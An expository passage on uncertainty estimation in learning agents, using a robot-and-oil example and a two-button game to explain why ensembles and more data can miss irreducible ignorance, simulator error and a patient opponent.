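An agent may be unable to learn a fixed unknown from the data it collects. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, with an example that also applies to the yard. Suppose there is a 50% chance of oil by the gate, and the robot never goes near the gate. The odds stay even however many steps it takes elsewhere. If the robot always slips on oil and never slips otherwise, a single step by the gate would show whether there is oil there.

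The uncertainty about the oil is epistemic by the usual formula but not by the usual definition, because more data of the same kind never reduce it. Young therefore distinguishes between what an agent can learn from more data of the same kind and what it can learn only by collecting data elsewhere. Between these two cases, the speed of learning depends on how often the robot visits the gate. If it goes there on one step in 10,000, a log of 1,000 steps will probably contain no information about the oil.

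Ensembles can miss this kind of ignorance almost completely. Young simulated a case that, in the yard example, would mean the robot slips by the gate with probability 0.9 if there is oil and 0.1 if there isn't. The mutual information between the slip and the oil is then 0.368, and walking elsewhere doesn't change it. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on many such cases, and their estimate of the mutual information fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end.

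The networks agreed because they had all learned the best available prediction, a 50% chance of a slip. The uncertainty estimate would have been right only if half of them had predicted 90% and the other half 10%, so better training made the estimate worse.

Disagreement between trained models can also be meaningless when many solutions fit the data. For linear models with more parameters than data points, Young proves that the variance between trained models depends on the size of their random starting weights. Doubling that size quadruples the variance, even though the engineer's knowledge has not changed.

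Networks trained in the same simulator can also make the same wrong prediction. The earlier robot falls on 5% of steps in simulation and 8% in reality. Five networks trained on a million simulated steps will all predict about 5%, so the variance between their predictions is almost zero. The variance within each prediction is about 0.0475, which is correct for the simulator. Neither variance reflects the error of three percentage points. Adding networks doesn't help, because they would be trained in the same simulator. Several simulators with different physics might produce different predictions, but only for the features in which they differ.

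### An opponent who waits

An opponent is harder to detect than oil because she can choose what the data look like. Suppose a fair coin sets the wiring in the first 1,000 rounds of the two-button game. The coin may go on setting it forever, or an opponent may have been tossing the coin and may start choosing the wiring herself once the rewards are large enough.

Each possible record of the first 1,000 rounds has the same probability under both explanations. By Bayes' rule, an engineer who initially assigned the opponent explanation a 10% probability must therefore still assign it 10% after those rounds, and a million more rounds of coin tosses wouldn't change that. A counting model would attribute almost all the variance to chance. This would be correct for those rounds, but an agent that inferred it could safely press left every time would earn nothing once the opponent took over.

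One step by the gate can reveal the oil because oil doesn't react to the robot. The engineer can test for an opponent in a similar way, by staging rounds with high rewards. If the wiring becomes unfavourable to the agent every time, she has good evidence of an opponent. If it doesn't, she has learned much less, because an opponent who recognises the test can toss the coin again.

The agent also cannot rely on its own confidence. KataGo often estimated a high chance of winning until just before it lost its ring of stones, because its estimate did not account for the trap.

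Some opponents leave a pattern, such as always pushing the robot from the left, but others don't. So an engineer who finds no pattern in her log can't conclude that nobody is trying to make the robot fall. To rule that out, she needs other evidence, such as who can get near the robot and what they would gain from a fall.
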